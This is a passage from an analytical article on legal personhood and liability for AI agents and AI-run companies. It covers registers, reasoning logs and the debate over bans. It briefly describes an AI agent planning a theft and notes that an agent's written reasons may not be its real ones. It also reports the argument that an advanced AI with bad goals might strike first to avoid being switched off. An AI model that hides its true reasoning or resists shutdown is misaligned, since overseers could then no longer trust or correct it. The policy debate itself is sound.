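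Hoel and Aguirre want every company that operates in a jurisdiction to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. According to Markovic, they accept they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as that human, or how far one jurisdiction may restrict companies formed in another. The human would also be a poor source of compensation. Someone with $200,000 in savings could go to prison for a crime but could not repay $100 million, so the manufacturer would still need a claim against a firm.

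Their second proposal is a national register that gives each AI agent something like a licence plate and links it to a human supervisor. This would help a victim who did not know whose agent had done the damage, as long as the operator had registered it. To put pressure on operators that don't register, Hoel and Aguirre suggest that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, could help cut M-corps off from banks.

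They would also ban AI reasoning that people cannot read and make developers of opaque agents bear more liability. Delaware's draft requires a log of what an agent did, but not why. A readable record of its reasoning could show when the agent began planning the theft. However, such logs may run to millions of documents, and an agent's written reasons may not be its real ones. The added liability would at least remove the advantage of building an agent whose decisions nobody can examine in court.

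### The case for waiting

AI Frontiers considers the bans premature, although it agrees that today's language models probably should not be legal persons. It argues that the bans would make it hard for states to test whether the threat of losing money or computing power would make future agents obey the law.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the three people who proposed A-corps, go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that an advanced AI with bad goals has a reason to strike first if humans can switch it off or take what it has. Rights to own property, make contracts and sue would, they say, let it gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. The argument assumes an AI that makes long-term plans and trusts courts to protect it, and no experiment has shown that legal rights would have this effect. Nor is the argument a reason to excuse the developer, since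 an AI could own property while its developer remained liable for the harm the AI did.

The Regulatory Review objects that the bans are too categorical and close the question permanently. The second claim is overstated, because a legislature can repeal its own statute. AI Frontiers argues more carefully that laws are often hard to undo once passed. It prefers narrower bans, such as those on AI voting or access to bank accounts, and small trials of limited legal status.

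Supporters of bans can use the point about repeal in their own favor. If legislators granted AI some form of personhood that shielded AI companies from liability, the companies would lobby to keep it. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects personhood to insulate AI companies from claims and wants courts to treat AI as a tool under ordinary product liability law. The public seems to agree that AI should be treated as a tool. In a June 2026 poll cited in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too*, 77 percent of registered voters said that AI should always be treated as a tool under human control. But people who call AI a tool may still disagree about whether its maker or its user should pay when it does harm.

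The two sides agree more on liability than on personhood. AI Frontiers accepts that any law granting AI legal status should keep human-run companies responsible for harm. A legislature could enact that part now by providing that any future legal status for an AI system or AI-run company will not reduce what its developer, deployer or owner owes. Such a law would protect the manufacturer's existing claims without deciding whether an AI could ever be a person.
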